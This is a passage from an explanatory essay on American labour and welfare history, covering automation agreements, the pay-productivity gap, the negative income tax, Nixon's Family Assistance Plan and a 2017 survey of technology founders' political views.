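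Employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. Part of the fund guaranteed registered men a minimum number of paid hours a week if machines reduced their work, but not if trade fell. The rest paid for benefits such as early retirement, which let employers shrink the workforce without dismissing anyone. If the union stopped work in breach of the agreement, employers could hold back up to $13,650 for each day of the stoppage. Trade grew so much in the 1960s that employers never had to pay out the guarantee.

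The deal appealed to shipowners because it freed them from "restrictions on the introduction of labor-saving devices", a phrase quoted in Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*. Some on the docks criticized it. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a local history of San Francisco, describes the deal as the union's submission to a speed-up and blames it for new divisions among dockworkers.

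### Workers outside both bargains

Those divisions followed from the wording. The fund covered only "present fully registered" men, so casual workers, men with partial registration and anyone who joined later got nothing. Shipping containers eventually removed most of the old dock work. The people who might have done that work in the 1970s had no part in the 1960 deal, in which the members at the time sold something that partly belonged to those who came later.

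GM's annual raise went only to workers who kept their jobs, so those replaced by machines got no share of the extra output. Reuther conceded this weakness when he made a guaranteed annual wage the union's next aim. In 1955 Ford met part of that demand by agreeing to top up state unemployment benefit for workers it laid off. Most American workers were not in a union, even when membership peaked in the mid-1950s at about a third of employees. Farm and domestic workers had no federal right to bargain. Employers and some union branches kept many Black workers out of the skilled trades, and so out of the better-paid jobs in unionised industries.

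### How welfare became part of the job

The UAW wanted private programmes to supplement public ones, not replace them. Reuther told members that the union would fight both in Congress and at the bargaining table, because the law would provide only a basic minimum. In the same issue of its newspaper as *GM Contract Goes Into Effect Following Heavy Approval Vote* (1950), the union asked each member for a dollar to campaign for a national health programme that would give whole families complete medical care.

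Congress did not pass that programme, so car workers got only the employers' half of the plan. Klein (2004), in *The Politics of Economic Security*, argues that American firms had used workplace benefits since the late nineteenth century to keep unions and government regulators at a distance. The contracts of the 1950s gave unions more influence over those benefits but still tied the benefits to the job. Once millions of unionised workers had health insurance through an employer, they had less reason to fight for a public scheme, and the retired, the unemployed and the low-paid had less power to win one without them.

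Taxpayers helped to pay for this private workplace welfare. The dockworkers' agreement required employers' payments into the fund to be tax-deductible, and the two sides would have had to renegotiate if the government had refused the deduction. In 1954 Congress confirmed that employees owed no income tax on health insurance bought by their employer. These subsidies went to people with good jobs, and someone who lost such a job to a machine could lose the wage, the health insurance and future pension rights together.

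### Whether business wanted public social insurance

In *Capitalists against Markets* (2002), the political scientist Peter Swenson disputed the usual account of social insurance, in which workers won it from reluctant employers through unions and elections. Korpi (2006), a sociologist who defends the usual account, summarizes Swenson as claiming that employers played a central and active role in building welfare states.

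Swenson starts from competition between firms. Suppose one company spends 5 cents an hour on pensions for its workers and a rival spends nothing. If the government taxes both at 3 cents an hour to fund a public pension, the first company can cut its own scheme by 3 cents and pay no more than before, while the rival's costs go up. Large firms with generous benefits had good reason to want this during the Depression, when competitors were undercutting them. Swenson argues that the drafters of the Social Security Act of 1935 designed it with such firms in mind and expected their support once it was law. Executives from General Electric, Standard Oil of New Jersey and Eastman Kodak sat on the advisory council that helped shape the act.

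Hacker and Pierson, in *Business Power and Social Policy*, an article from the same year, object that business support for a law is poor evidence that business wanted one. Executives who expect Congress to act anyway will back the mildest bill available, even if they would prefer no bill. They also think it is a mistake to infer that business influenced a policy because the policy later suited it. In their account, employers' main power came from the threat to move to another state, so states did little for fear of losing them. The Depression weakened business politically and moved decisions to Washington, and firms could not escape federal law so easily. The National Association of Manufacturers, the main lobby for industry, opposed the 1935 act.

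Hacker and Pierson better explain why the act passed when it did, since the competitive motive had existed before the Depression without producing a law. Swenson's mechanism helps explain why large firms later accepted the programme, and the car industry shows how the two arguments fit together. In 1949 Ford rejected the union's pension demand and proposed an 18-month freeze on all economic issues, but it gave in that September. Chrysler held out through a strike of about 100 days. At both companies the $100 pension included Social Security, so every extra dollar of public pension saved the company a dollar. Union pressure had given these employers a financial interest in a larger public programme, and in 1950 Congress raised Social Security benefits by about 77%.

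### The gap in numbers

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions, publishes the best-known comparison of pay and productivity. Its pay series covers wages and benefits for production and non-supervisory workers, who are about 80% of private-sector employees. Its productivity series covers the whole economy and subtracts wear and tear on buildings and machines from output. The changes below are adjusted for inflation and come from its figures through the first quarter of 2026.

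| Period | Productivity | Hourly pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1948–1973 | +115% | +94% |
| 1973–1995 | +19% | −3% |
| 1995–2026 | +64% | +36% |
| 1973–2026 as a whole | +95% | +32% |

If pay had kept up with productivity since early 1973, it would now be about 48% higher. The Institute dates the break to 1979, but this makes little difference because neither series changed much between those years. Dividing the period at 1995 is more informative, because real pay fell for the two decades before then while productivity grew slowly. Since 1995, pay has grown moderately and productivity has grown faster. Slow growth and unequal growth both held back the typical worker.

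### How the choice of measure changes the gap

The measured gap depends heavily on whose pay is counted. In *Productivity and Pay* (2018), Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers estimate that median hourly compensation rose only 11% between 1973 and 2016, while productivity rose 75%. Half of all workers earn more than the median and half earn less. Mean pay rose much faster than the median because it includes the pay of executives, surgeons and software engineers, whose earnings grew faster than everyone else's.

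Leaving out benefits makes the gap look larger, because health insurance has taken a growing share of what employers spend on each worker. Counting benefits is right for measuring labour costs, but it overstates the growth in living standards if premiums rise faster than the quality of care. A worker's measured pay then rises even if the cover stays the same.

The choice of price index also matters, as it did in Crafts's work on Britain. Suppose that hourly pay rises from $20 to $60 while the prices of everything a country produces double and the prices of what workers buy rise by 120%. Pay has then risen by 50% relative to output prices but only 36% relative to consumer prices. This 14-point gap appears even if workers and owners divide income exactly as before. Something like this happened in the United States, where computers and other equipment that firms buy became cheaper relative to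 the housing and medical care that households buy. Consumer price indexes can also differ from one another, and using one that rises 0.3 points a year more slowly makes pay look about 17% higher after 53 years.

In *Does Productivity Still Determine Worker Compensation?* (2016), the Harvard economist Robert Lawrence made several of these corrections together. He compared the mean compensation of all workers with productivity after depreciation, and found that the two grew together until 2001, with no break in 1973. The Institute replies that its choices are suited to a different question, whether typical workers share in the rise in living standards that productivity makes possible. Together, the results show that labour as a whole kept its share until about 2001, but most workers did not get a proportionate part of it.

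Stansbury and Summers then tested whether productivity growth still raises pay. Pay can fall behind productivity because productivity growth no longer raises it, or because something else pulls pay down even as productivity growth raises it. They compared three-year averages of pay and productivity growth, controlling for unemployment. The table shows how much extra pay growth accompanied each additional percentage point of productivity growth between 1973 and 2016.

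| Whose pay | Extra growth in pay, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Median and mean workers | 0.7 to 1 |
| Production and non-supervisory workers | 0.4 to 0.7 |

The link was therefore weaker for the workers in the Institute's series, but it had not disappeared. Stansbury and Summers estimate that median pay would have been about 41% higher by the end of the period if productivity had kept growing at its pre-1973 pace, and about 33% higher if the ratio of mean to median pay had stayed at its 1973 level. These estimates are good evidence that faster growth would reach workers through wages, but they rest on a correlation from four decades in which machines still needed workers, and they also imply that other forces cancelled much of the benefit.

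### Unions, automation, trade and market power

Typical pay has lagged behind mean pay since the 1970s, and mean pay has lagged behind productivity since about 2001. Separating these two gaps makes much of the disagreement about causes easier to follow, because an explanation can fit one well and the other badly.

Frank Levy and Peter Temin, in *Inequality and Institutions in 20th Century America* (2007), attribute the earlier pattern to institutions: strong unions, contracts modelled on the Treaty of Detroit, a high minimum wage and steep taxes on top incomes, all of which weakened around 1980. They accept that technology and trade also did damage, but think that institutions determined how much. The Economic Policy Institute's *The widening productivity-pay gap* gives a similar list and adds economic policies that tolerated high unemployment. The sociologists Bruce Western and Jake Rosenfeld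 estimated in 2011 that the decline of unions explained between a fifth and a third of the growth in wage inequality since 1973. By that estimate, the decline of unions, which most technology founders in a 2017 survey wanted to weaken, had a large effect, but most of the growth had other causes. Unions also declined partly because factories automated or moved abroad, so the causes are hard to separate.

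In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2022), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that automation was the main cause. They treat production as a set of tasks that either workers or machines can do. When a machine takes over a task, the people who specialised in it earn less unless the cost saving creates enough demand for their other work. Acemoglu and Restrepo divided Americans into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and place of birth, and measured how much each group had depended on routine tasks in industries that automated quickly. This exposure accounted for between 50% and 70% of the changes in relative wages between groups from 1980 to 2016, and the result held when they allowed for the decline of unions and for market power.

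Stansbury and Summers object to explanations of this kind. If technology drives pay and productivity apart, the gap should widen fastest when productivity grows fastest, and they found little sign of that. One answer, from Acemoglu and Restrepo, is that a machine can be just cheap enough to replace a worker without being much better at the job. A self-checkout till removes a cashier's work but saves the shop only a little, so wages fall while productivity hardly moves. This fits the slow growth after 1973, but it also means that their evidence is a weak guide to the effects of a technology that raises productivity a great deal.

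Trade hurt particular places and industries. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, in *The China Syndrome* (2013), attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports. Those imports came too late to explain why pay stagnated in the 1970s and 1980s, but their timing fits the fall in labour's share of income after 2000. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin, in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013), found that the share fell more in industries that were more exposed to imports.

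Market power also fits the later gap better. A firm with little competition can set its prices further above its costs, and the extra income goes to its owners. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated in 2020 that the average American firm's prices rose from 21% above the cost of an additional unit in 1980 to 61% above it. Other economists think this estimate is too high, because it depends on which expenses count as part of that cost. Autor and colleagues offered a milder version in the same year, in which the most productive firms in each industry have grown larger and spend a relatively small share of their income on labour. Customers may gain from such firms even as workers' share of income falls.

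Weaker unions and automation together best explain the gap between typical and mean pay, and they probably reinforced each other. At GM in 1950, a union could turn new machinery into a raise for every worker who stayed, whereas a non-union employer that installs the same machine doesn't have to raise pay.

### The labour share in 2026 and the part played by AI

Labour's share of output in US businesses outside farming was about 65% in the early 1950s, as Hiring Lab noted. By the second quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 52.8%. Part of the long decline is an artefact of how statisticians treat the self-employed, who do not pay themselves a separate wage. Statisticians have to estimate how much of their income is pay, and Elsby and colleagues traced about a third of the decline up to the time of their study to the way this was done.

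Small changes in the labor share are not very reliable until the Bureau of Labor Statistics has revised them. Fortune's *U.S workers just took home their smallest share of capital since 1947* gave a record low of 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025. Hiring Lab later described 54.1% in the first quarter of 2026 as the lowest share ever, which makes sense only if the Bureau had since raised the earlier figure. In March 2026 the Bureau also raised its estimate of productivity growth in the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, after finding that people had worked fewer hours than it first thought.

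Reuters' *US third-quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* (2026) linked rapid productivity growth in late 2025, and lower labour costs, to heavy investment in AI. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) was more cautious about the second quarter of 2026, when output grew by 1.7% and hours worked by only 0.3%. It listed early effects of AI as one possible cause, alongside greater efficiency and a better match between workers and jobs. *The record gap between corporate profits and worker pay* (Ma, 2026) reported a warning from Diane Swonk, chief economist at the accounting firm KPMG, about an "undercurrent of betrayal" among workers. Her warning concerns trust and does not explain what caused the gap.

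AI could lower labour's share of income without replacing anyone, because companies that make chips or run data centres earn a lot with few employees. National figures cannot separate this effect from the loss of jobs to software, but they do limit how much of the long decline AI can explain. Labour's share has fallen twelve points since the early 1950s. Fortune put the average for this decade at 55.6%, so more than nine of those points were lost before the latest fall. Even if AI caused all of the drop below that average, it would account for less than a quarter of the decline.

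## The negative income tax and Nixon's Family Assistance Plan

The American pay agreements of the 1950s gave nothing to people without a job. In the 1960s, economists with very different politics proposed giving these people cash, and in 1969 President Nixon, a Republican, asked Congress to guarantee an income to families with children. Some supporters of a guaranteed income thought automation would soon end most work, while others did not expect this and wanted cash because they distrusted the welfare state.

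### Friedman's proposal

The free-market economist Milton Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, accepted that governments should relieve poverty. He argued that when one person pays to relieve poverty, everyone who dislikes seeing it gains, so private donors may give too little unless they know that others will give too. But he thought public help should go to people because they are poor, rather than because they are farmers, pensioners or union members, and should not interfere with prices or wages. He objected to minimum-wage laws, farm price supports and general old-age benefits on these grounds.

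His alternative was to extend the income tax below zero. The tax then exempted $600 of income per person. People who earned more than their exemptions paid tax, and Friedman proposed that people who earned less should receive part of the shortfall, say half. A person with no income would get $300 a year, and a family of four $1,200. In general:

Payment = *G* − *t* × earnings

*G* is the guarantee and *t* is the rate at which the government withdraws it. The payment ends when earnings reach *G* ÷ *t*, which for this family is $1,200 ÷ 0.5, or $2,400. If the family earned $1,000, it would receive $700 and have $1,700 in total. Relief programmes at the time generally cut aid by a dollar for every dollar earned, so *t* was 100% and a low-paid job could leave a family no better off.

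The formula also shows the main difficulty with every scheme of this kind, which is that it cannot combine a high guarantee, a strong reward for work and a low cost. Hazlitt (1969), a journalist who attacked the plan from the right, used $3,000 as an example of a poverty line. If the government guaranteed that much and reduced the payment by 50 cents for each dollar earned, payments would continue up to earnings of $6,000, roughly the median family income when Friedman wrote. Reducing it by 75 cents instead would end payments at $4,000, but a family would then keep only 25 cents of each extra dollar.

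Friedman wanted the payments to replace what he called "the present rag bag of measures". He calculated that American governments had spent $33 billion on welfare of all kinds in 1961, enough to give nearly $6,000 to every household in the poorest tenth. Raising the poorest fifth to the income of the households just above them would have cost less than half of the $33 billion. But that total included Social Security pensions, which also went to people who were not poor, and much of the apparent saving would have come from those pensioners.

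His own main worry was that a majority might vote itself payments at the expense of a minority. He saw no protection against this except voters' self-restraint.

### Why economists on the left agreed

*Welfare without the Welfare State* (Zamora Vargas, 2022) traces the negative income tax to Friedman's years as a government statistician in the 1930s and early 1940s. He had to help decide questions such as whether wine counted as food in a cost-of-living index, and he came to think that officials should not define what people need. Many economists were reaching a similar view because they no longer believed that science could compare one person's satisfaction with another's, and they increasingly relied on prices to measure what people wanted. The Second World War then expanded the federal income tax, which had reached at most 8% of working people before the war. By 1945 two-thirds of Americans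 paid it, so a tax office could plausibly send money out as well as collect it.

Keynesian economists such as James Tobin and Paul Samuelson could therefore support the same design as Friedman and disagree with him only about the size of *G* and *t*. In May 1968, 1,200 economists signed a petition for a negative income tax, according to Coyle and Wildavsky's *Social Experimentation in the Face of Formidable Fables*.

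### Automation as a reason for a guaranteed income

In a March 1964 memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) also called for a guaranteed income, but for a different reason. The signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling, the civil rights organiser Bayard Rustin and James Boggs, a Detroit car worker. They thought "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines, would soon allow almost unlimited production with very little labour.

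The committee argued that most people can buy goods only because they have jobs. If machines replace workers, those workers buy less, firms cannot sell all they could make, and more people lose their jobs. Poverty could then persist in an economy capable of abolishing it. The committee noted that productivity had grown by more than 3.5% a year since 1960 while unemployment stayed at 5.5% or higher. It estimated that more than 8 million people wanted work but had none, twice the official number, and concluded that everyone should have an adequate income as a right.

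This right would replace the existing "patchwork of welfare measures", which sounds like Friedman's rag bag. But Friedman wanted cash payments so that the government could do less, while the committee also wanted the government to do much more, through large public works, up to a million low-cost homes a year, training for an extra 100,000 teachers annually and democratic economic planning.

That same year, Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress. *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), its report, rejected the forecast that work would disappear. Productivity growth had risen from 2% a year before 1947 to 3.2% afterwards, but the commission saw no sign that it would become too fast for higher demand to absorb. The commission blamed unemployment on slow economic growth, and noted that the unemployment rate had fallen from 5.4% to about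 4% after the 1964 tax cuts.

The economist Robert Theobald, who signed the memorandum, had written that unemployment was bound to rise and that "No conceivable rate of economic growth will avoid this result", a passage reprinted in The Nation's *This Week in 'Nation' History*. Daniel Bell, who served on the commission, later called the cybernetic revolution "illusory" because productivity had never jumped, according to *The Triple Revolution*, an encyclopedia article on the memorandum.

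The commission nevertheless recommended a minimum income for families. Fewer than a quarter of the 35 million Americans in poverty received any public assistance. The commission asked Congress to study a negative income tax and proposed that the government employ people who could find no other work. Its members included Walter Reuther of the car workers' union and the heads of IBM, Texas Instruments and Polaroid. Thomas Watson of IBM dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers, because his company sold them, but recorded no objection to the minimum income. Some technology leaders of the 1960s thus backed redistribution without believing that their machines would end work. They said it was needed because many people had not shared in the wealth that technology created.

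### What Nixon proposed

President Richard Nixon had opposed a guaranteed income during his 1968 campaign. Zamora Vargas recounts that Nixon's "eyes lit up" when Daniel Patrick Moynihan, his adviser on cities, told him that the Family Assistance Plan would eliminate many social workers' jobs. In his August 1969 *Special Message to the Congress on Reform of the Nation's Welfare System*, Nixon proposed replacing Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the main cash benefit for poor families.

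Each state set its own level for that benefit, and the average payment to a family of four ranged from $39 to $263 a month. In most states it went only to homes without a father, which gave a low-paid man a financial reason to leave. Nixon offered a family of four $1,600 a year from the federal government, whether or not the father was at home. The family could earn $720 a year with no cut in its benefit, then lost 50 cents of benefit for each additional dollar it earned.

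Nixon gave the example of a father who earned $2,000. The plan ignored the first $720 and reduced the family's $1,600 payment by half of the remaining $1,280, or $640. The family therefore received $960, for a total income of $2,960. Payments stopped when earnings reached $720 + ($1,600 ÷ 0.5), or $3,920. Under the existing system, no state helped a family whose father worked full time, however little he earned.

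Nixon insisted that the Family Assistance Plan was not a guaranteed income for everyone, which he thought would "wipe out the basic economic motivation for work". The plan excluded single adults and couples without children. Adults who could work had to accept a suitable job or training or lose their own part of the payment, though not their children's. Mothers of children below school age were exempt. For families with children, though, the plan had the same structure as Friedman's negative income tax. Nixon expected it to add $4 billion to federal spending in its first year, including $600 million for training and child care.

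The House of Representatives passed the plan in April 1970, but the Senate Finance Committee voted it down that November. The House passed a second version in 1971, with a withdrawal rate of two-thirds and a $2,400 guarantee that replaced food stamps. The table compares the two versions for a family of four.

| Yearly earnings | Payment, 1969 plan | Payment, 1971 bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $1,600 | $2,400 |
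| $2,000 | $960 | $1,547 |
| $3,000 | $460 | $880 |
| $3,920 | $0 | $267 |
| $4,320 | $0 | $0 |

The guarantee was 50 percent larger, but the higher withdrawal rate kept the break-even point close to its old level. A worker whose earnings rose from $2,000 to $3,000 would have kept $500 of the increase under the first plan and $333 under the second. The Senate would not accept this version either, and Congress dropped the family programme in October 1972.

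### Opponents on the right and the left

Conservatives on the Finance Committee found a flaw in the simple formula, which left out the other benefits that poor families often received, each with its own withdrawal rate. For example, a family would gain nothing from earning another dollar if it lost 50 cents of its cash payment and 25 cents of food stamps, and paid 20 cents more in public housing rent and 5 cents in payroll tax. Families could also lose Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, altogether once their earnings passed a limit. Senator John Williams of Delaware used official figures to show that some families would be worse off if they earned more.

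The administration had to revise the bill, and the Senate Finance Committee's *H.R. 16311, the Family Assistance Act of 1970* (1970) compared what families would get from several programmes at once. In June Nixon (1970) offered to bring Medicaid, food stamps and public housing into line with the plan's principles. But the problem came from adding a negative income tax to other benefits, which Friedman had meant it to replace. Friedman had strongly endorsed the first version, but according to Zamora Vargas he later opposed the plan because it weakened the incentive to work. The US Chamber of Commerce also turned against it for this reason.

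Some libertarians objected to the principle of a negative income tax. In *For a New Liberty*, the economist Murray Rothbard complained that it would make the dole "easy" and "automatic". On this view, the simplicity that Friedman admired was a fault, because inconvenience and shame had kept some people from claiming welfare.

Critics on the left mainly objected to the low guarantee and the work requirement. The official poverty line for a family of four was about $3,700 in 1969, more than twice Nixon's guarantee. The National Welfare Rights Organization, which represented people on welfare, demanded $5,500. Many social workers condemned the work requirement, and one writer in their professional journal called it "compulsory work or starvation for mothers of school-age children".

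Coyle and Wildavsky offer a less flattering explanation of the welfare rights group's opposition. Most of its members lived in northern states that already paid more than the federal minimum, so they had little to gain from the plan, while the poorest families in the South had much to gain. The group also recruited by helping members claim special grants, which a uniform payment would have made less important. But members also faced a real risk of lower benefits. The average welfare payment for a family of four was $171 a month, or $2,052 a year. Nixon's $1,600 minimum alone would have cut that average by 22%, and payments in the most generous state by about half. His plan avoided these cuts by requiring states to maintain existing benefits, but the 1971 bill left out that requirement.

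### The deserving and the undeserving poor

In *Cultural categories and the American welfare state*, the sociologist Brian Steensland (2006) argued that beliefs about who deserves help shape American policy, along with interests and institutions. Widows, disabled people and low-paid workers were seen as deserving, while able-bodied adults without jobs were not. Nixon's plan put the working poor and unemployed parents into one programme under one formula. In his book on the plan's failure, Steensland (2007) concluded that erasing this distinction was among the plan's greatest obstacles.

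Polls from the time partly support him. Gallup found in December 1968 that 62% of Americans opposed guaranteeing a family of four $3,200 a year and 32% were in favour, but 79% favoured guaranteeing enough work to earn the same amount. Despite this opposition to a guaranteed income, 65% told Gallup in August 1969 that they had a favourable opinion of Nixon's proposals, which he had presented as a way to move people from welfare to work.

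The best evidence for Steensland is what Congress did pass. In 1972 it created a guaranteed federal income for elderly, blind and disabled people, whom few voters expected to work. In 1975 it added the earned income tax credit, which rises with wages at first and then shrinks. A parent with no earnings gets nothing. Moffitt (2003) describes the credit's growth in the 1990s as a negative income tax on a larger scale than Friedman had imagined. In Friedman's formula, however, the credit's *G* is zero, so it subsidizes work without providing an income floor.

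The distinction is a weaker explanation for why the plan lost when it did, because the House had passed it twice under the same public attitudes. Widerquist, reviewing Steensland's *The Failed Welfare Revolution*, suggests that Nixon might have got it through the Senate in 1970 if he had tried harder. Coyle and Wildavsky think the plan died because liberal leaders treated it as an insult when they could have used it as a starting point for negotiation. The sociologist Jill Quadagno argued in 1990 that the plan also threatened southern employers, who depended on cheap Black labour. In the lowest-paying state, a family of four on welfare received $468 a year, and the plan's $1,600 would have more than tripled that.

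These accounts are more compatible than they sometimes seem. Opponents with different motives together had enough votes to stop the bill in the Senate. Beliefs about who deserves aid, which still appear in surveys, then determined which parts of the bill survived.

### What the experiments found

Economists could not tell from theory alone how a negative income tax would affect work. A mother on welfare who had been losing a dollar of benefits for every dollar she earned would now keep half her earnings, which gave her more reason to take a job. But the plan could also lead a low-paid father who had received no help to work fewer hours, since he would get a payment and lose half of each extra dollar he earned. Between 1968 and the early 1980s, the federal government ran four experiments to measure the effect. Researchers randomly assigned low-income families to receive a guaranteed income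 or to serve as a comparison group, then tracked how many hours each group worked.

The economist Philip Robins compared the results in 1985. On average, husbands worked about 5% fewer hours, or roughly two weeks of full-time work a year. Wives worked about three weeks less, which was around a fifth of their hours because they had worked less to begin with. Critics were right that people would work less, but few of the men stopped working altogether. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund, has since tested cash payments again.

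Politicians acted before these figures were available. The first experiment, in New Jersey, had barely begun when Nixon announced his plan. In February 1970 officials released early findings, reporting no sign that people worked less and even a hint that they worked more. After government auditors criticised this, officials said instead that work had declined slightly. Supporters in Congress kept citing the more favourable findings, and the chairman of the House committee in charge of the bill told members that the final report would show success.

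Coyle and Wildavsky doubt that any of this changed votes, since members of Congress rarely mentioned the experiment. Later findings did more damage to the case for guaranteed income. Researchers in Seattle and Denver reported that guaranteed payments made couples more likely to separate, which undercut Nixon's argument that his plan would keep families together. Congress had long since lost interest by the time a re-analysis disputed that result in 1990.

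### One grant in place of everything

Charles Murray, a libertarian political scientist, took Friedman's idea of replacing welfare programmes with cash further than Nixon had. In 2006 he proposed that the government abolish all its transfer programmes, including Social Security and the health schemes Medicare and Medicaid, and give every citizen aged 21 or over $10,000 a year. His 2016 version raised this to $13,000, but recipients had to spend $3,000 of it on health insurance. People could earn $30,000 before the grant began to shrink, and it never fell below $6,500.

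Murray's case rests on more than saving money. By 2016 he was also arguing that machines might soon do a large share of existing jobs, which brings his plan close to the 1964 memorandum. He thought a guaranteed grant would revive families, neighbourhoods and charities, because people could no longer leave problems to a government office, and anyone known to have an income could no longer claim to have nothing to contribute. A low-paid worker without children, who gets very little from existing programmes, would gain thousands of dollars a year.

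In *Welfare for Markets*, their 2023 history of basic income, Anton Jäger and Daniel Zamora Vargas explain why this combination has attracted such different people. They argue that support for cash grew as politicians and economists lost faith in public services and planning. Market liberals liked that it left prices alone, many on the left liked that it did not tell poor people how to live, and Silicon Valley entrepreneurs later took it up for similar reasons. Zamora Vargas says most supporters, from socialists to Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, share a suspicion of state bureaucracy. That describes Friedman and Murray well but fits the signatories of 1964 badly, since they asked for a guaranteed income and a great deal of public planning in the same document.

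In 1931, the British economic historian R. H. Tawney gave the main argument against replacing services with cash. High individual incomes, he wrote, "will not purchase the mass of mankind immunity from cholera, typhus, and ignorance". An equal share of the money can be a poor substitute for a service such as health care. For example, a government might spend $1 million a year on care for 100 people, of whom 90 need $1,000 of treatment each and 10 need $91,000 each. If it closes the service and gives everyone $10,000, the 90 healthy people gain $9,000 each, and the 10 sick people are each $81,000 short. Insurance can solve this only if healthy people pay far more than their own care costs.

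Murray saw the problem and proposed to make insurers treat the whole population as a single pool, which would spread the cost without reducing it. Americans' health care cost about $10,300 per person in 2016, more than three times the $3,000 he set aside. The insurance policies would therefore have had to exclude a great deal of care or rely on very large savings.

Retired people would have lost the most. The average retired worker received about $16,000 from Social Security in 2016, and Medicare spent more than $12,000 per member. Murray's $13,000 would have replaced both, leaving the average retired worker at least $15,000 a year worse off. He replied that people could invest part of the grant from the age of 21, which would help those who started young and invested successfully, but not those who were already 70. Parents would have received nothing extra for their children, so a single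 mother of two would have received the same $13,000 as a man living alone.

An OECD estimate for Britain shows the same difficulty as Murray's figures. In 2017 the organisation, whose members are mostly rich countries, calculated that Britain could pay each adult about £230 a month if it replaced most cash benefits for people below pension age with a basic income at no extra cost. That was roughly a third of the poverty line for a person living alone.

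## The 2017 survey of American technology founders

In February 2017 two political economists at Stanford and a technology journalist put the same questions to hundreds of technology founders, political donors and ordinary Americans. Their survey is a better guide to the industry's views than the few famous Silicon Valley entrepreneurs who attracted attention by supporting cash payments. *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018) found that most founders wanted higher taxes on the rich and universal health care, but also weaker unions and less regulation of business. This combination was much rarer among the donors and the public.

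### Who answered

The researchers drew a random sample of 8,499 founders and chief executives from the 2013 listings of Crunchbase, a database of technology companies and the people who run them. After small trial surveys, they registered their predictions and approached 4,245 people they had not yet contacted. Of these, 691 (16%) replied. The researchers excluded 88 who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States, so the results describe about 600 people.

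Most respondents were millionaires, and the typical one had founded and still ran a company with around 100 employees. Their companies had raised more than $19.6 billion from investors.

For comparison, the researchers surveyed 1,152 people who had given money to the Democratic or Republican party, including many from the top 1% of donors, and 1,636 members of the public. Only 4.4% of the public sample, about 72 people, were millionaires, so comparisons between founders and other millionaires are rough.

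### Support for taxes, opposition to regulation

Three-quarters of the founders had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and 9% had supported Donald Trump. They were about as liberal as other Democrats on taxes and social programmes, but closer to Republican donors on employment and unions.

| Position | Founders in favour |
| --- | --- |
| Higher taxes on people who earn over $1 million | 83% |
| Higher taxes on people who earn over $250,000 | 76% |
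| Universal health care, even if taxes go up | 82% |
| More federal spending on the poor | 59% |
| Making it easier to fire workers | 82% |
| Less influence for labour unions | 74% |
| Not regulating Uber as strictly as taxis | 70% |

Only 18% of Democratic donors and 33% of Democratic voters wanted unions to have less influence. Most people in both groups wanted the government to make it harder to fire workers.

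The founders were not libertarians in the usual sense. The survey asked whether people would like to live in a society where the government provided only defence and police, so that everyone could be "left alone to earn whatever they could". Only 23.5% of founders agreed, compared with 68.4% of Republican donors and 5.1% of Democratic donors. But 43.8% of ordinary Democrats agreed, which is hard to reconcile with their support for social programmes. Some people may have liked the idea of being left alone without thinking about what such a government would stop doing.

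To test the combination directly, the researchers asked everyone to pick one of four statements about taxing the wealthy to fund social programmes and regulating business tightly.

| Statement chosen | Founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Democratic public | Republican public | Millionaires in the public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tax and regulate | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% | 53.8% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
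| Tax, don't regulate | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 36.3% | 34.5% | 30.3% |
| Regulate, don't tax | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 6.0% | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| Neither | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% | 3.9% | 27.4% | 28.8% |

Altogether 78% of founders chose a statement in favour of taxing the wealthy, and 79% chose one against tight regulation. The word "tightly" probably raised the second figure, since a person can reject tight regulation and still want some regulation.

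The researchers wrote in Good Authority, a political science publication, that the typical founder thinks the government should let markets work with little regulation and then redistribute generously. In Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley's long-term politics*, Ferenstein, the journalist on the team, linked this view to optimism about growth. Eighty per cent of the founders would choose economic growth over policies that increased equality but slowed growth. Ferenstein said they believed that a more productive society can give more away.

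This promise of abundance includes redistribution, so it avoids the conflict between predicting wealth for everyone and cutting social programmes. But it depends heavily on Congress passing new taxes. The car workers of 1950 got their share of productivity growth through a union contract, which didn't require a tax. If unions weaken and the new taxes never pass, workers lose one way of sharing in the gains without getting another.

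More of the founders disagreed than agreed that the government does a good job of running programmes for the poor, and on average they preferred private management of publicly funded programmes. Friedman had similar doubts about public agencies, but he wanted to replace most programmes with cash. The survey's measure of support for redistribution covered taxes, health care and spending on the poor, but not a basic income.

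### The explanation from values

Broockman and colleagues argue that people have lasting values that influence both their politics and their choice of career. An industry that attracts people with particular values will therefore have its own political outlook, which may not match either party's. The researchers predicted that four values would matter among founders:

| Value | Example of a question | Political view it should predict |
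| --- | --- | --- |
| Low authoritarianism | Should a child learn obedience or self-reliance? | Liberal on social issues |
| Cosmopolitanism | Do you hold a passport? Have you eaten sushi? | For trade and immigration |
| Low racial resentment | Would Black people be better off if they tried harder? | For redistribution |
| Faith in markets and entrepreneurs | How much do entrepreneurs contribute to the economy? | Against regulation |

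Founders scored as predicted on all four. The link between race and redistribution comes from earlier research, which found that Americans' views on welfare depend a good deal on what they think of the minorities they imagine receiving it. Steensland saw the same kind of judgement about who deserves help behind the defeat of Nixon's plan. But asking whether Black people try hard enough is close to asking who deserves help, so the correlation explains less than it seems to. The researchers acknowledge that their data cannot establish causation.

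### Tests of self-interest

A simpler explanation is that founders oppose whatever would cost their companies money. The researchers tested this by asking about industries in which most founders have no stake.

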